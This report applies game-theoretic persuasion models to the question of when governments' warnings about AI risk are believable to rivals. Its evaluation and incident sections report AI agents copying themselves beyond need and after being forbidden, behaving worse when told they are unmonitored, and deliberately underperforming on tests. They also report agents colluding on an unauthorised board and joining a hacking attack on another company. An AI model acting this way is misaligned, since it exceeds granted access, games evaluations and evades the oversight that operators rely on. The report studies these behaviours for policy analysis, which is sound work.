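Governments often warn rivals and address their own legislatures in the same speech, and the two audiences can respond differently. Suppose a warning of danger would lead the legislature to restrict the country's own AI laboratories and the rival to slow down. It is then unclear whether either audience can believe the government.

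Farrell and Gibbons's model has one sender, two audiences and two possible states of the world. Each audience picks one of two actions, and the sender's payoff is the sum of what it gets from each audience's action. Talk is credible to an audience if, in both states, the sender does at least as well by telling the truth as by successfully lying. When the sender speaks in public, both audiences hear the same thing, so its gains from honesty with each are added together.

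The table shows three invented governments. Each figure is what the government gains by telling the truth instead of lying, assuming its listeners believe it. All three want the rival to slow down even if the danger isn't real, so when it isn't, each does worse by being honest with the rival.

| | Legislature: danger real / not real | Rival: danger real / not real | Public total: danger real / not real | Who can believe the government |
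|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government A | +1 / +3 | +3 / −2 | +4 / +1 | Both, if it speaks in public |
| Government B | +1 / +3 | +3 / −5 | +4 / −2 | Only the legislature, in private |
| Government C | −1 / +3 | +3 / −2 | +2 / +1 | Both, but only in public |

Government A would lie to the rival in private but not in public, because a false public warning would also bring needless restrictions on its own laboratories, and these would hurt A more than the rival's slowdown would help it. Farrell and Gibbons call this one-sided discipline.

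Government B has so much to gain from a slower rival that it would accept those restrictions. Its public warnings are therefore not credible, even to its own legislature. This loss of credibility is called subversion, and Farrell and Gibbons think it could affect summit meetings, where speaking only in public might produce only "vacuous posturing". Such a government can still brief its legislators honestly in private, if the rival can't listen in.

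In private, Government C would mislead both audiences. It would tell its legislators that AI is safe, to protect its laboratories from restrictions, and tell the rival that AI is dangerous. In public, both audiences hear the same message, so its incentives to understate and to exaggerate the risk cancel out, an effect called mutual discipline. A rival therefore has some reason to trust a warning more if the sender's own legislature also heard it and could act on it.

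The audiences might still not listen, because there is always another equilibrium in which they ignore the talk and the sender says nothing meaningful. But Farrell and Gibbons expect honest talk where it is possible, as long as both audiences' default actions suit the same state of the world. That condition holds here. Without new information, the legislature leaves the laboratories alone and the rival races, and both actions suit a world without danger. If the rival had already slowed down while the legislature was still leaving the laboratories alone, the government would have what it wanted from both and might prefer to stay vague.

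Behaviour in the laboratory fits the theory reasonably well. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov had volunteers play a game of this type, with one sender and more than one receiver. Senders passed on more information in games where honest talk is possible in theory than in games where only empty talk is, and adding a second receiver changed what the sender told the first.

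## What makes a warning believable?

Most official reports are more credible than a speech but less credible than a test whose rules nobody can bend. A foreign government can't easily tell whether a national AI institute published exactly what it found or what a minister told it to find. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) models this situation. A sender announces how an institution will produce a report. With probability χ, called the sender's credibility, the institution follows the announced rules. Otherwise, the sender learns the truth and chooses the message itself. The receiver sees the message but doesn't know who chose it. The model becomes Bayesian persuasion when χ = 1 and cheap talk when χ = 0.

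### How much trust an alarm needs

A sender that wants a slowdown will report an alarm whenever it gets to choose the message. Suppose the institute has a perfect test and announces that it will raise an alarm only if the danger is real. The rival should still expect false alarms, because the sender produces one in every safe case where it interferes. In the running example, all 20 dangerous cases end in an alarm, and so do 80 × (1 − χ) of the safe ones. In general, the rival slows down if

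p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − χ)) ≥ t

and solving for χ gives the least credibility at which an alarm still works:

χ* = 1 − p(1 − t) / (t(1 − p))

With a prior of 0.2 and a threshold of 0.5, χ* is 0.75. If the rival's trust in the sender is below 0.75, no test design can help, because a perfect test is the most convincing one the sender could announce.

The best slanted test raised a false alarm in 25% of safe cases, which is the most this rival will tolerate from slanting and interference combined. A fully trusted sender can use the whole 25% for slanting. At a credibility of 0.9, possible interference takes up 10 points, so the announced test can have a false-alarm rate of only about 17%. At 0.75, possible interference takes up all 25 points, and the test can't be slanted at all. The chance of a slowdown stays at 40% down to a credibility of 0.75, then falls to zero. Lipnowski and colleagues call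 such a drop a "collapse of trust" and prove that, whenever the sender benefits from commitment, one occurs for some prior and some level of credibility. It rarely happens at full credibility, so a very small doubt about a trusted institute usually does little harm.

How credible a warning must be depends heavily on how worried the rival already is. The right-hand column is for a rival slightly behind a racing sender. That rival's threshold was about 0.67 in Roussel and colleagues' model.

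| Rival's prior | χ* at a threshold of 0.5 | χ* at a threshold of 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

A rival with a prior of 0.4 will act on an alarm even if it thinks the sender rewrites two out of three reports. Rivals with lower priors need to trust the sender more, and they are the ones a worried state most wants to reach. But a sender needs less trust if it stops racing. For a rival that is level with the sender and has a prior of 0.05, the required credibility χ* is about 0.93 if the sender races and about 0.4 if it has visibly paused.

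These figures assume a perfect test. With the 80/10 test, the rival in the running example must put χ at 0.88 or higher, because the test's errors already make an alarm weaker evidence.

Distrust can even help the rival if it has more than two options. Lipnowski and colleagues show this with a head of state, a central bank and an investor, and their numbers also work here. Suppose the rival's risk estimate starts at 0.5, and the rival races below 0.25, slows down from 0.75, and does extra safety work in between. The sender's payoff is 2 from a slowdown and 1 from safety work. A fully credible sender chooses a vague test that leaves the estimate at 0.25 or 0.75 with equal probability, for an average payoff of 1.5. If the sender's credibility χ is only 2/3, the vague test no longer produces a slowdown, and the sender has to announce a test that reveals the truth. The sender's average payoff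 falls to 1.33, while the rival's rises from 0.25 to 0.33 because it learns more. If χ falls any lower, the sender can't get a slowdown and may as well say nothing.

### Announcing the test first

A sender can raise the rival's χ by leaving itself fewer ways to interfere with the evidence. In the earlier example, a sender secretly ran the 80/10 test up to five times, published the first alarm, and moved a suspicious rival only to 0.38. Suppose it instead tells the rival beforehand which AI system it will test, how many runs it will do and what score counts as an alarm, and then publishes all five results. If the runs are independent, three alarms out of five take the rival to 0.86, while two take it down to 0.15. The rival slows down about 20% of the time, compared with never when the runs were secret.

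The plan also has to cover results that aren't alarming. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* cites a count of 4,209 drug trials whose sponsors had to report results to the American regulator in 2018 and 2019. Only about 41% met the one-year deadline, so a legal duty to report doesn't guarantee that results appear on time.

Announcing one test also doesn't stop the sender from running others in secret. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* shows when this matters. If the rival knows that the sender can run at most three more tests, the sender can run three meaningless ones and publish all the results, which proves that it has hidden nothing. A test centre with a known amount of computing time might be able to do something similar. If the rival doesn't know the limit, the warning's credibility depends on whether the announced test could leave the sender wanting more evidence.

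In the running example, the ideal slanted test gives the sender no reason to keep testing. After an alarm the rival slows down, so the sender has nothing more to gain, and a quiet result proves that racing is safe. The rival therefore has no reason to suspect further tests, and the sender still gets its 40% chance of a slowdown. The 80/10 test does give the sender a reason to continue, because a quiet run leaves the rival's estimate at 0.05 and two alarms in later runs would raise a trusting rival's estimate to 0.78. A sensible rival would therefore discount alarms that turned up after a quiet announced test. The same problem arises if an alarm persuades the rival only to do extra safety work, because the rival will wonder whether the sender then looked for conclusive proof and didn't find it.

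Kamenica and Gentzkow showed that a sender with verifiable evidence may not need to commit to publishing it. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) reaches a similar result if silence brings the response the sender likes least. The running example meets this condition, because the sender's least preferred response is racing and the rival already races when it hears nothing.

A rival that can't see an institute's tests for AI risk might still be able to see how often the institute raises an alarm. *Credible Persuasion* (2022) models a receiver who observes only how often the sender issues each message, so the sender can switch, without being detected, to any other test that issues the same messages equally often. Suppose the rival knows that 40% of the institute's reports are alarms. If the institute values every slowdown equally, it gains nothing by moving an alarm from a dangerous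 case to a safe one, so the rival can still believe the alarms. But if a slowdown is worth more to the institute when the technology is safe and the lead is worth having, it will move the alarms to the safe cases, and the rival should ignore them. *Credible Persuasion* finds that persuasion fails completely in markets with adverse selection, where one side knows more than the other about what it is selling. Governments also issue few warnings about loss of control, so a rival would have few to count.

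### Paying to be believed

A sender can also make a warning costly to send. Patell and Guest describe four kinds of costly signal, which differ in when the sender bears the cost and whether it can avoid it. They apply these to promises of restraint, and this report applies them to warnings in the last column of the table.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Example in Patell and Guest | For a warning about danger |
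|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public vow to respect other states' sovereignty | A penalty if outside engineers can't reproduce the reported failure |
| Sunk | Now, whatever happens | Mobilising troops | Withdrawing a profitable AI system |
| Installment | Later, whatever happens | Maintaining a nuclear base abroad | Paying for permanent inspectors in its own laboratories |
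| Reducible | Now, with a chance to recover it later | Building bomb shelters | Building emergency shutdown systems |

Patell and Guest doubt that sunk and installment costs can demonstrate restraint. An aggressive state gains more than a restrained one from calming its rivals, since it can later dominate them. It would therefore make the same sacrifices and wait.

With a warning, by contrast, the sincere sender has more to gain from being believed. Suppose the rival's slowdown is worth 2 to any sender, because the sender gains ground, and another 10 if it averts a real catastrophe. A sender that thinks AI is safe would give up at most 2 for that slowdown, while one that is sure of the danger would give up as much as 12. If withdrawing a product means losing 3, only the second sender would be willing to do it, so the rival could tell them apart.

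That gap is narrower if the sender itself keeps racing. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the rival's pause then cuts the risk only from 15% to 12.3%, or by about 18%. This makes the slowdown worth 2 + 1.8 = 3.8 to the sincere sender, so the price has to fall between 2 and 3.8, and the rival has to know this. Patell and Guest also warn that powerful AI could make sums that seem large today look trivial. If the lead alone made a slowdown worth 50 to the sender, paying 3 would not show that it was sincere.

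Tying hands could make a warning believable if the sender faced a larger penalty for a false alarm than for a true one. *Ex-post Individually Rational Bayesian Persuasion* (2023) reports Nguyen and Tan's finding that a sender is more credible when the penalty depends on both the message and the truth. If a false alarm has a 25% chance of exposure, the penalty must be above 8 to outweigh the 2 that an insincere sender gains. The usual penalty is a loss of reputation at home and abroad, but Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country benefited. Voters might be just as forgiving of a false warning that slowed the adversary down.

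Patell and Guest point out that a state's aims can shift with the people in charge. Its fear of AI could fade in the same way, and installment costs can help a rival tell whether it has. Strictly, an installment cost is one that the sender can't escape, but in practice a new government could dismiss the inspectors. Each year they stayed would therefore give the rival some evidence that the fear had lasted.

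Reducible costs may suit warnings better than promises. For example, bomb shelters are expensive in peacetime and pay for themselves only in a war, and emergency shutdown systems would pay for themselves only in a real accident. Suppose the systems cost 3 and would save 4 if the danger were real. A sender that puts the probability of danger at 0.6 expects to recover 2.4, for a net cost of 0.6. A sender that puts it at 0.05 expects to recover 0.2, for a net cost of 2.8. If the rival's slowdown is worth between 0.6 and 2.8 to the sender, only the worried sender builds the systems. However, the rival might instead conclude that the sender is preparing to race further.

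### Asking for a mutual slowdown

What the sender asks the rival to do can be evidence in itself. In this report's own illustration, the rival's slowdown is worth 2 to the sender, as before, the sender's own slowdown costs it 3, and averting a real catastrophe is worth 10. The sender's payoffs, if the rival agrees, are:

| What the sender asks for | Danger is not real | Danger is real |
|---|---|---|
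| Only the rival slows down | 2 | 2 or more |
| Both slow down | 2 − 3 = −1 | 2 − 3 + 10 = 9 |

Every sender would like its rival to slow down alone, whether or not the danger is real, so asking for that gives the rival no evidence of danger. A sender that knew there was no danger would lose by asking for both to slow down, so if a sender that knows the truth asks for this, the rival can conclude that the danger is real.

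A real government has only an estimate of the danger, q. Its expected payoff from a mutual slowdown is 10q − 1, which is positive when q is above 0.1. A request for one therefore shows only that the sender puts the danger above 10%, which may not impress a rival whose own estimate is already 20%. A bigger sacrifice shows that the sender's estimate is higher. If the sender would give up 7 through its own slowdown, it comes out ahead only if its estimate is above 0.5.

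The sender's position in the race matters for the same reason. A state that is far behind may lose little by slowing down. If it loses 1 by slowing down and gains 2 when the rival does, it benefits from a mutual slowdown even if AI is perfectly safe, so the rival learns nothing about the danger from its proposal. The leader's proposal is more convincing because the leader has more to lose by slowing down.

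This works only if the rival can check that the sender has slowed down. If the sender can race in secret, it avoids the loss of 3, so even a sender that thinks AI is safe will propose a mutual slowdown. The risk of being caught may not deter the sender, because if it only loses the rival's cooperation, it is no worse off than if it had never proposed the slowdown. Discovery therefore has to bring some further penalty. The sender can instead slow down first, but it loses 3 for nothing if the rival doesn't follow.

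Checking is hard because the rival needs to know about both the projects it can see and those it can't. Patell and Guest, discussing a similar problem, suggest that ruling out secret data centres might require rather invasive measures, such as tracking large amounts of computing power across a whole country.

### A record of being right

Governments that deal with each other for decades have another reason to be truthful, because a lie today makes the next warning less believable. Suppose the sender has a perfect test, and the rival learns after each warning whether it was true and permanently ignores the sender after one lie. An honest sender gets a slowdown in 20% of rounds. Lying in a safe round gains one extra slowdown but loses an average of 0.2 slowdowns in every later round, so honesty is the better strategy if the sender expects more than five further rounds of equal importance.

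Best and Quigley (2017), in *Persuasion for the Long Run*, ask how far such incentives can replace commitment. Their patient sender talks to a sequence of receivers, and does as well as a committed sender only if the receivers can monitor it perfectly and the best committed test is "partitional", meaning that each state of the world always leads to the same message. Full disclosure is partitional, but the best slanted test isn't, because a safe world only sometimes produces an alarm. A sender relying on its reputation can therefore sustain honest warnings in this example, but it can't get the full 40%.

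The monitoring condition is hard to meet for warnings about loss of control, because if the rival slows down and no disaster follows, nobody learns whether the danger was real. A useful record would have to consist of smaller claims that the rival can check, such as a prediction that a particular AI system will disable its monitoring software under stated conditions.

It also matters how much detail the rival sees in the sender's record. According to the journal version, *Persuasion for the long run*, if receivers see all the feedback, persuasion often requires them to punish the sender along the way, which causes a loss even if they monitor its accuracy perfectly. If they see only rough summary statistics, as on a review site, the sender can match the result of Bayesian persuasion without that loss. Presumably this is because receivers who see every case can tell when the sender could raise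 more false alarms without damaging its record. An international body that published each state's overall accuracy every few years might therefore do better than one that ruled on every warning as it came.

Repeated talk seems to help a little even when nobody finds out who was right. *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* (2026) shows that it can give the sender any payoff the sender could reach in a single round with partial commitment.

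Reputation does the least to make warnings believable near the end of the race. A state about to win a decisive advantage has few later interactions in which a reputation for honesty would help it, and Patell and Guest note that other countries might no longer be able to punish it. Its rival therefore has the least reason to believe its last warning, which is the one that matters most.

### What people do in the laboratory

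*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) tested these ideas on people playing for money. According to the 2019 working paper, the 384 participants were New York University undergraduates, and each played 25 paid rounds as either a sender or a receiver, with a new partner each time.

In each round, the computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver guessed its colour and earned $2 for a correct guess. The sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. Here, red represents "racing is dangerous", and guessing red represents slowing down.

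The sender first announced a plan, such as "say red whenever the ball is red, and half the time when it is blue". The sender then saw the ball and could secretly change the plan. The message the receiver got followed the announced plan with probability χ, which was 20%, 80% or 100% and known to everyone. Senders could say anything in half of the sessions, while in the other half their messages were verifiable, so they could stay silent but couldn't call a blue ball red.

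With a prior of 1/3 and a threshold of 1/2, χ* is 0.5. In theory, messages without verification should carry no information at 20% commitment and a fair amount at 80% and 100%. With verification, commitment should instead reduce the information. A sender that can't commit has to show every red ball, because the receiver will take silence to mean blue. A fully committed sender can announce that it will stay silent about every red ball and half of the blue ones, and the receiver will then guess red when it hears nothing.

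Fréchette and colleagues measured how much information the messages carried by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a perfectly rational receiver would make given the sender's actual plans. A score of 0 means the messages gave the receiver no useful information, and 1 means they fully revealed the colour.

| | χ = 20% | χ = 80% | χ = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverifiable, predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
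| Unverifiable, observed | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Verifiable, predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Verifiable, observed | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

The collapse below χ* was clear in the data. At 20%, unverifiable messages carried no useful information, and receivers' guesses hardly depended on senders' announced plans. At 100%, receivers were much more likely to guess red when the announced plan made a "red" message stronger evidence.

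The results departed most from the theory at full commitment, where verifiable messages should be no more informative than unverifiable ones but were more than twice as informative (0.77 against 0.34). Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of the gap to "commitment blindness", in which senders act as if nobody will hold them to their plans. At 80% commitment with unverifiable messages, about 30% of the plans amounted to saying "red" whatever color the ball was, which persuades nobody, while about 46% were close to what the theory recommends. When messages are verifiable, the same blindness makes senders reveal everything, which does the receiver no harm. A government that had promised to follow fixed rules might likewise be tempted to sound the alarm in every report, and evidence that the rival can verify limits the damage.

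On average, receivers became steadily more likely to guess red as the evidence grew stronger, rather than switching at exactly 50%. Given this behavior, the most profitable plan for a sender was more honest than the theoretical one, although it still involved some slanting. This is another reason for a sender to aim well above the threshold.

Other experiments that Fréchette and colleagues review have mixed results. In cheap-talk experiments, senders usually reveal more than the theory predicts, and receivers trust them too much. Aristidou and colleagues (2019) simplified the task and found that senders' plans were on average close to the theoretical optimum. Senders also got more out of receivers by choosing what to reveal than by offering them money.

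Jin and colleagues (2020) found that when messages were verifiable, receivers tended not to be suspicious enough of senders who disclosed nothing, so senders withheld more. If officials react the same way, a rival's estimate may fall less after a silence than in the earlier calculation, and senders will feel less pressure to publish reassuring results. Senders can also disclose verifiable evidence in a form that is hard to read, and De Clippel and Rozen (2020) found that some did so deliberately, even when they had full commitment.

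Newer experiments focus on selective reporting, which is perhaps the most likely way for an AI warning to lose its value. Degan, Li and Xie (2023) studied persuasion through selective disclosure, and Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego ran another such study, *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, with Agata Farina and Alessandro Ispano. Students guessing the colour of a ball for $2 are in a very different position from two governments, which have more time, more advice and far more to lose. But the experimenters told the participants exactly what χ was, an advantage that governments lack.

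## Which evidence can be shared, and what does it give away?

A rival can check a warning more easily if it knows the details of the sender's AI systems, but the sender usually has reasons to keep those details secret. How much checking the warning conflicts with keeping the details secret depends on the kind of evidence.

| Kind of evidence | Who can check it | How the sender could slant it | What it gives away |
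|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety research | Any laboratory with similar AI systems | Publish only the alarming studies | Methods that may also make AI systems more capable |
| Evaluation results | Few outsiders, unless they have the test and the system | Choose the wording of the test, the threshold or the run | How capable the sender's systems are |
| Evaluation tools | The rival's own engineers | Build a test that raises too many false alarms | Little, unless the tools include ways to get the best out of a system |
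| Third-party audits | The auditor | Pick a friendly auditor or limit what it sees | A lot to the auditor, less to the rival |
| Joint testing | Both states | Prepare the system beforehand | Direct access to systems and test equipment |
| Incident reports | The victims and outside investigators | Report only some incidents | Security weaknesses, and what the systems can do |

Rival countries already share published research. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. But some safety techniques also improve performance. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system on people's judgements of its answers and makes it safer and more useful. A sender that publishes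 such a method to support its warning also helps the rival build better AI.

### Results from a Chinese laboratory

A sender can slant evaluation results without reporting anything false. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) contains enough detail to show how. The lab tested 18 AI models from American, Chinese and European developers in seven risk areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication and collusion between AI agents. It sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones, and no model reached red, which means developers should suspend work on the model or its release.

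In the self-replication experiment, each model ran as an agent on a cluster of computers and had to keep its service healthy while requests piled up. The instructions didn't mention copying, but the agent could ease the load by launching copies of itself, and three copies were enough. The laboratory ran ten trials per model.

| Model | Trials in which it copied itself | Trials in which it launched more copies than it needed |
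|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72b (Alibaba) | 100% | 100% |
| QwQ-32b (Alibaba) | 100% | 100% |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 90% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8b (Meta) | 0% | 0% |

The laboratory then told four of the models that they were not allowed to use or interfere with the cluster's resources. This cut o4-mini's copying from 90% of trials to 20%. When the instructions added that another agent would replace it if it failed, the figure rose to 30%. Qwen3-32b, another Alibaba model, copied itself in 90% of trials under both sets of instructions.

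A sender could therefore truthfully report that o4-mini copied itself 90% of the time, or 20%, depending on which instructions the sender chose. With ten trials per model, these percentages are rough. A sceptical rival could also object that launching copies is a normal way to handle heavy traffic. The rival would find it harder to explain away an agent that kept launching copies after being forbidden to use the resources.

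The choice of threshold matters just as much. In an honesty test, the laboratory asked each model neutral questions to find out what it believed, then pressured it to say something else. The laboratory set the yellow line at an honesty score of 0.4, and every model passed. But six of the 21 model versions scored between 0.45 and 0.49, so a line at 0.5 would have put them in the yellow zone.

The laboratory also looked for models that behave worse when they appear to be unmonitored. Multi-step attempts to extract harmful answers from DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 13% of the time when it was told that evaluators were monitoring it, and 35% of the time when it was told that nobody was. This put it just past the laboratory's early-warning line for that test. The laboratory nevertheless reported in its summary that no model crossed the yellow line for uncontrolled AI research, apparently because it found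 no such pattern in a second test that it considered more realistic.

Chinese researchers have continued this work in 2026. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updates the Shanghai assessment with 13 newer models, eight of them Chinese, and adds a self-replication scenario in which the agent faces repeated threats of termination. It also reports that a model can become dishonest on unrelated subjects when as few as 1% to 5% of its training examples are flawed. Researchers led by the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance have built a separate set of tests, described in *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, covers models that anyone can download.

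### Tests that the rival can run itself

If an American institute had announced that Alibaba's models copied themselves too freely while Anthropic's never did, Chinese officials might well have dismissed it as marketing, but they can't easily do so when the finding comes from Shanghai. The Shanghai researchers also used foreign tools, including Inspect, a testing platform developed by the UK's AI safety institute, and code released by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, which they adapted for the honesty test.

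Replication is the strongest answer to discounting, because a rival that runs the test on its own models doesn't have to rely on the sender's report.

Even a cherry-picked result can be useful if the rival can replicate it. In the earlier example, where the sender ran ten tests and published only the alarms, an alarm raised the rival's estimate only to 0.28. If the sender also shares the test, the rival can run it once on its own systems. An alarm then raises its estimate to about 0.75, and no alarm lowers it to 0.08.

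This assumes that the errors in the two sets of tests are unrelated. If the test is faulty, for example because it counts ordinary load management as an escape attempt, the rival will repeat the sender's mistake and its own positive result will add no evidence. The rival therefore needs to see the code and the full record of what the system did. It could also measure the false-alarm rate itself by running the test on a system that both states agree is harmless.

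A rival's own test may find no danger because its systems are less advanced. The rival might then conclude that only the sender's systems are dangerous, which could push it to race to build advanced AI first, as in Tan's saviour's trap. If the danger appears only in systems more capable than any the rival has, the rival can't replicate the sender's test.

Evaluation tools vary in what they give away. Bucknall and colleagues think that general evaluation software such as Inspect probably exposes no sensitive information. Elicitation techniques, which draw the best possible performance out of a system, are riskier to share. An early example was the instruction to "think step by step", which made language models much better at many tasks. A precise test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone trying to build that ability a score to aim for. By these standards, a test of honesty under pressure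 seems fairly safe to share, but a demanding test of self-replication may not be.

### Auditors and joint tests

A third-party auditor can examine material that the sender would never show its rival and publish only the conclusions. The rival then has to trust the auditor instead of the sender. This doesn't help much if the auditor depends on the sender for access or money, or answers to the sender's government.

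Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals cooperate on verifiable audits, in which others can confirm that the reported results are accurate. For example, researchers are already working on ways to check whether a developer trained a model on a particular dataset. A rival that helped develop the checking method would have more reason to trust it, but it might hide a backdoor that let it fake its own results. Bucknall and colleagues propose developing such methods in the open and paying people to find flaws.

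Joint testing prevents either team from hiding runs, because both see every result. The American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model in 2024. The difficulty between rivals is that the visiting team may need privileged access to the model and the testing equipment, and it could misuse either.

Even a joint test can mislead if the sender has prepared the system beforehand. Shanghai AI Lab told models to aim for particular low scores on a multiple-choice exam. DeepSeek-V3, which normally scored 80%, came within about 11 percentage points of the targets on average. If a system can do badly when told to, a developer could presumably instruct one to misbehave. To detect this, the visitors would need to see, as well as the system's answers, its instructions and training, which a developer least wants to show them.

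### Evidence that embarrasses the sender

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which investigated independently, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. OpenAI also published its own technical report.

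It is hard to argue that an American company staged this incident to slow China down. A sender that only wanted to frighten its rival would choose a warning that made AI look dangerous and its own laboratories look competent. OpenAI instead had to report that its agents had attacked another company, which could drive away customers and invite regulation. The report was a costly signal in the sense discussed earlier, because a sender that didn't believe in the danger would have had to accept these risks to send it.

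Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. A foreign government therefore didn't need to take OpenAI's word that the attack had happened, but it did have to rely on OpenAI and METR for the number of agents involved and their apparent reasons.

The same timing makes the report weaker evidence of candour, because OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet after the victim went public. Incidents that harm nobody outside the lab are easier to hide. Bucknall and colleagues note that existing databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, so they miss failures that never became public. A shared definition of an incident would make it easier to compare countries' records. Without that definition, a rival can't tell whether a single dramatic failure came from a hundred tests or a million.

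A rival might accept every detail of the incident and still draw a lesson that doesn't help the sender. It could decide that OpenAI was careless and that its own engineers would do better. It might also notice that hundreds of AI agents can organise a break-in without human direction, and want agents like that for itself. And because the engineers regained control, the incident is direct evidence only of a limited failure. To stop the rival in the running example, the incident would have to be at least four times as likely in a world where racing is dangerous as in one where it isn't.

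### What sharing costs

Bucknall and colleagues list four risks of cooperating with a rival on AI safety. The work could advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than the sender, expose secrets about other sensitive technology, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance through a backdoor. They judge that verification methods and shared protocols carry less risk than shared infrastructure and evaluations. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know, and many verification methods only confirm an existing claim.

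This ranking orders evidence by how safe it is to share, not by how persuasive it is. For example, a protocol that contains only common knowledge gives the rival little reason to change its estimate of the danger.

A proposal for the British and American AI safety institutes has the same tension. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) sorts information into three tiers based on whether it contains a company's secrets and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or harm national security. Thurnherr doesn't consider persuasion, so the last column of the table is inferred from the earlier discussion of what makes evidence believable.

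| Tier | Examples | Likely effect on a rival's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share by default | Evaluation standards, evaluation software, definitions of an AI incident | Small, except that software lets the rival run tests |
| Decide case by case | Detailed evaluation methods, results for released systems, risk estimates | Possibly large |
| Withhold by default | Results for unreleased systems, access to them, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies | Possibly largest |

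The evidence most likely to change a rival's mind is mostly in the tiers that Thurnherr would restrict, with good reason. Detailed incident reports could help thieves steal a model, and leaked evaluation results could point competitors towards research they hadn't thought worthwhile. Companies might also stop giving information to an institute that passed it on. Thurnherr was writing about a network of cooperating institutes, so sharing with a rival government would presumably call for even more caution.

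Some kinds of sharing reduce the conflict. Thurnherr says that less detailed incident reports might be safe to share, and a rival can use the evaluation software that the institutes would share by default to produce alarming results of its own. The United States made a similar compromise in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear explosions but did not reveal how its own weapons worked.

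### When a warning also reveals capability

An evaluation that finds an AI system able to hide from its developers is evidence of danger, but it also shows that the sender can build such a system. How a rival reacts to the second piece of news is the subject of Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). In their model, two states race to build a dangerous technology. Each starts with a capability x and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, but safety work slows it down, so its performance in the race is k = x − s. The first state's chance of winning is

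P(win) = e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

where m is the race's "decisiveness", or how reliably a small lead in performance leads to victory. The winner puts the technology to use. It works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that hits both states equally. Winning safely is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0. A state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − η, where η measures enmity. At η = 1, a state thinks that a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

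The formulas are simplest when the better performer always wins. A leader that knows its lead, Δ, chooses a safety level of Δ/η, up to a maximum of 1, where η is enmity. The state behind chooses (1 − η) times that level. A state that knows only its own capability, x, chooses x / (1 + η). The table applies these formulas to a rival with a capability of 1 and an enmity of 0.9.

| What the rival knows about the sender's capability | Rival's safety level |
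|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 |
| It is 0.1, far behind | 1.00 |
| It is 0.5 | 0.56 |
| It is 0.9, close behind | 0.11 |
| It is 1.1, slightly ahead | 0.01 |

A rival that learns it is far ahead can be careful and still be likely to win. If it learns the sender is close, it abandons most of its safety work. At a safety level of 0.11, it has an 89% chance of causing a disaster if it wins.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that races are generally safer when states know each other's capabilities, unless the race is highly decisive. In one simulation with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge makes the race more dangerous once decisiveness (m) rises above about 6. They argue that races grow more decisive as the technology nears completion, because states become surer of what it takes to win. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942,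 the United States could forecast fairly well how long a bomb would take, and it was spending far more to speed up the work. A sender that has to reveal its capabilities to give a warning is therefore better off doing so early.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with the Cold War. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production without proving it. The United States believed it was behind and built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that this race might not have happened if the Soviet Union had credibly shared its real capabilities. The Soviet Union did show what it could do when it launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, and the United States, which was close behind, sped up its own programme. Both cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they don't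 test it.

Emery-Xu and colleagues leave voluntary disclosure to future work, but they find that the race becomes safer when states, on average, think a disaster would be worse. An alarming evaluation could therefore make the rival more careful by raising its fear of disaster, but also less careful by showing that the sender is close to winning.

Roussel and colleagues' thresholds illustrate how the two effects might combine. A rival that thinks it is level with a racing sender would slow down after an alarm from the 80/10 test. But if the tested system is more advanced than anything the rival thought the sender had, and the rival realises that it is slightly behind, the rival's threshold rises to just above its risk estimate after the alarm, and it keeps racing. If the test had instead shown that the sender was slightly behind, the threshold would have fallen from 0.44 to 0.22.

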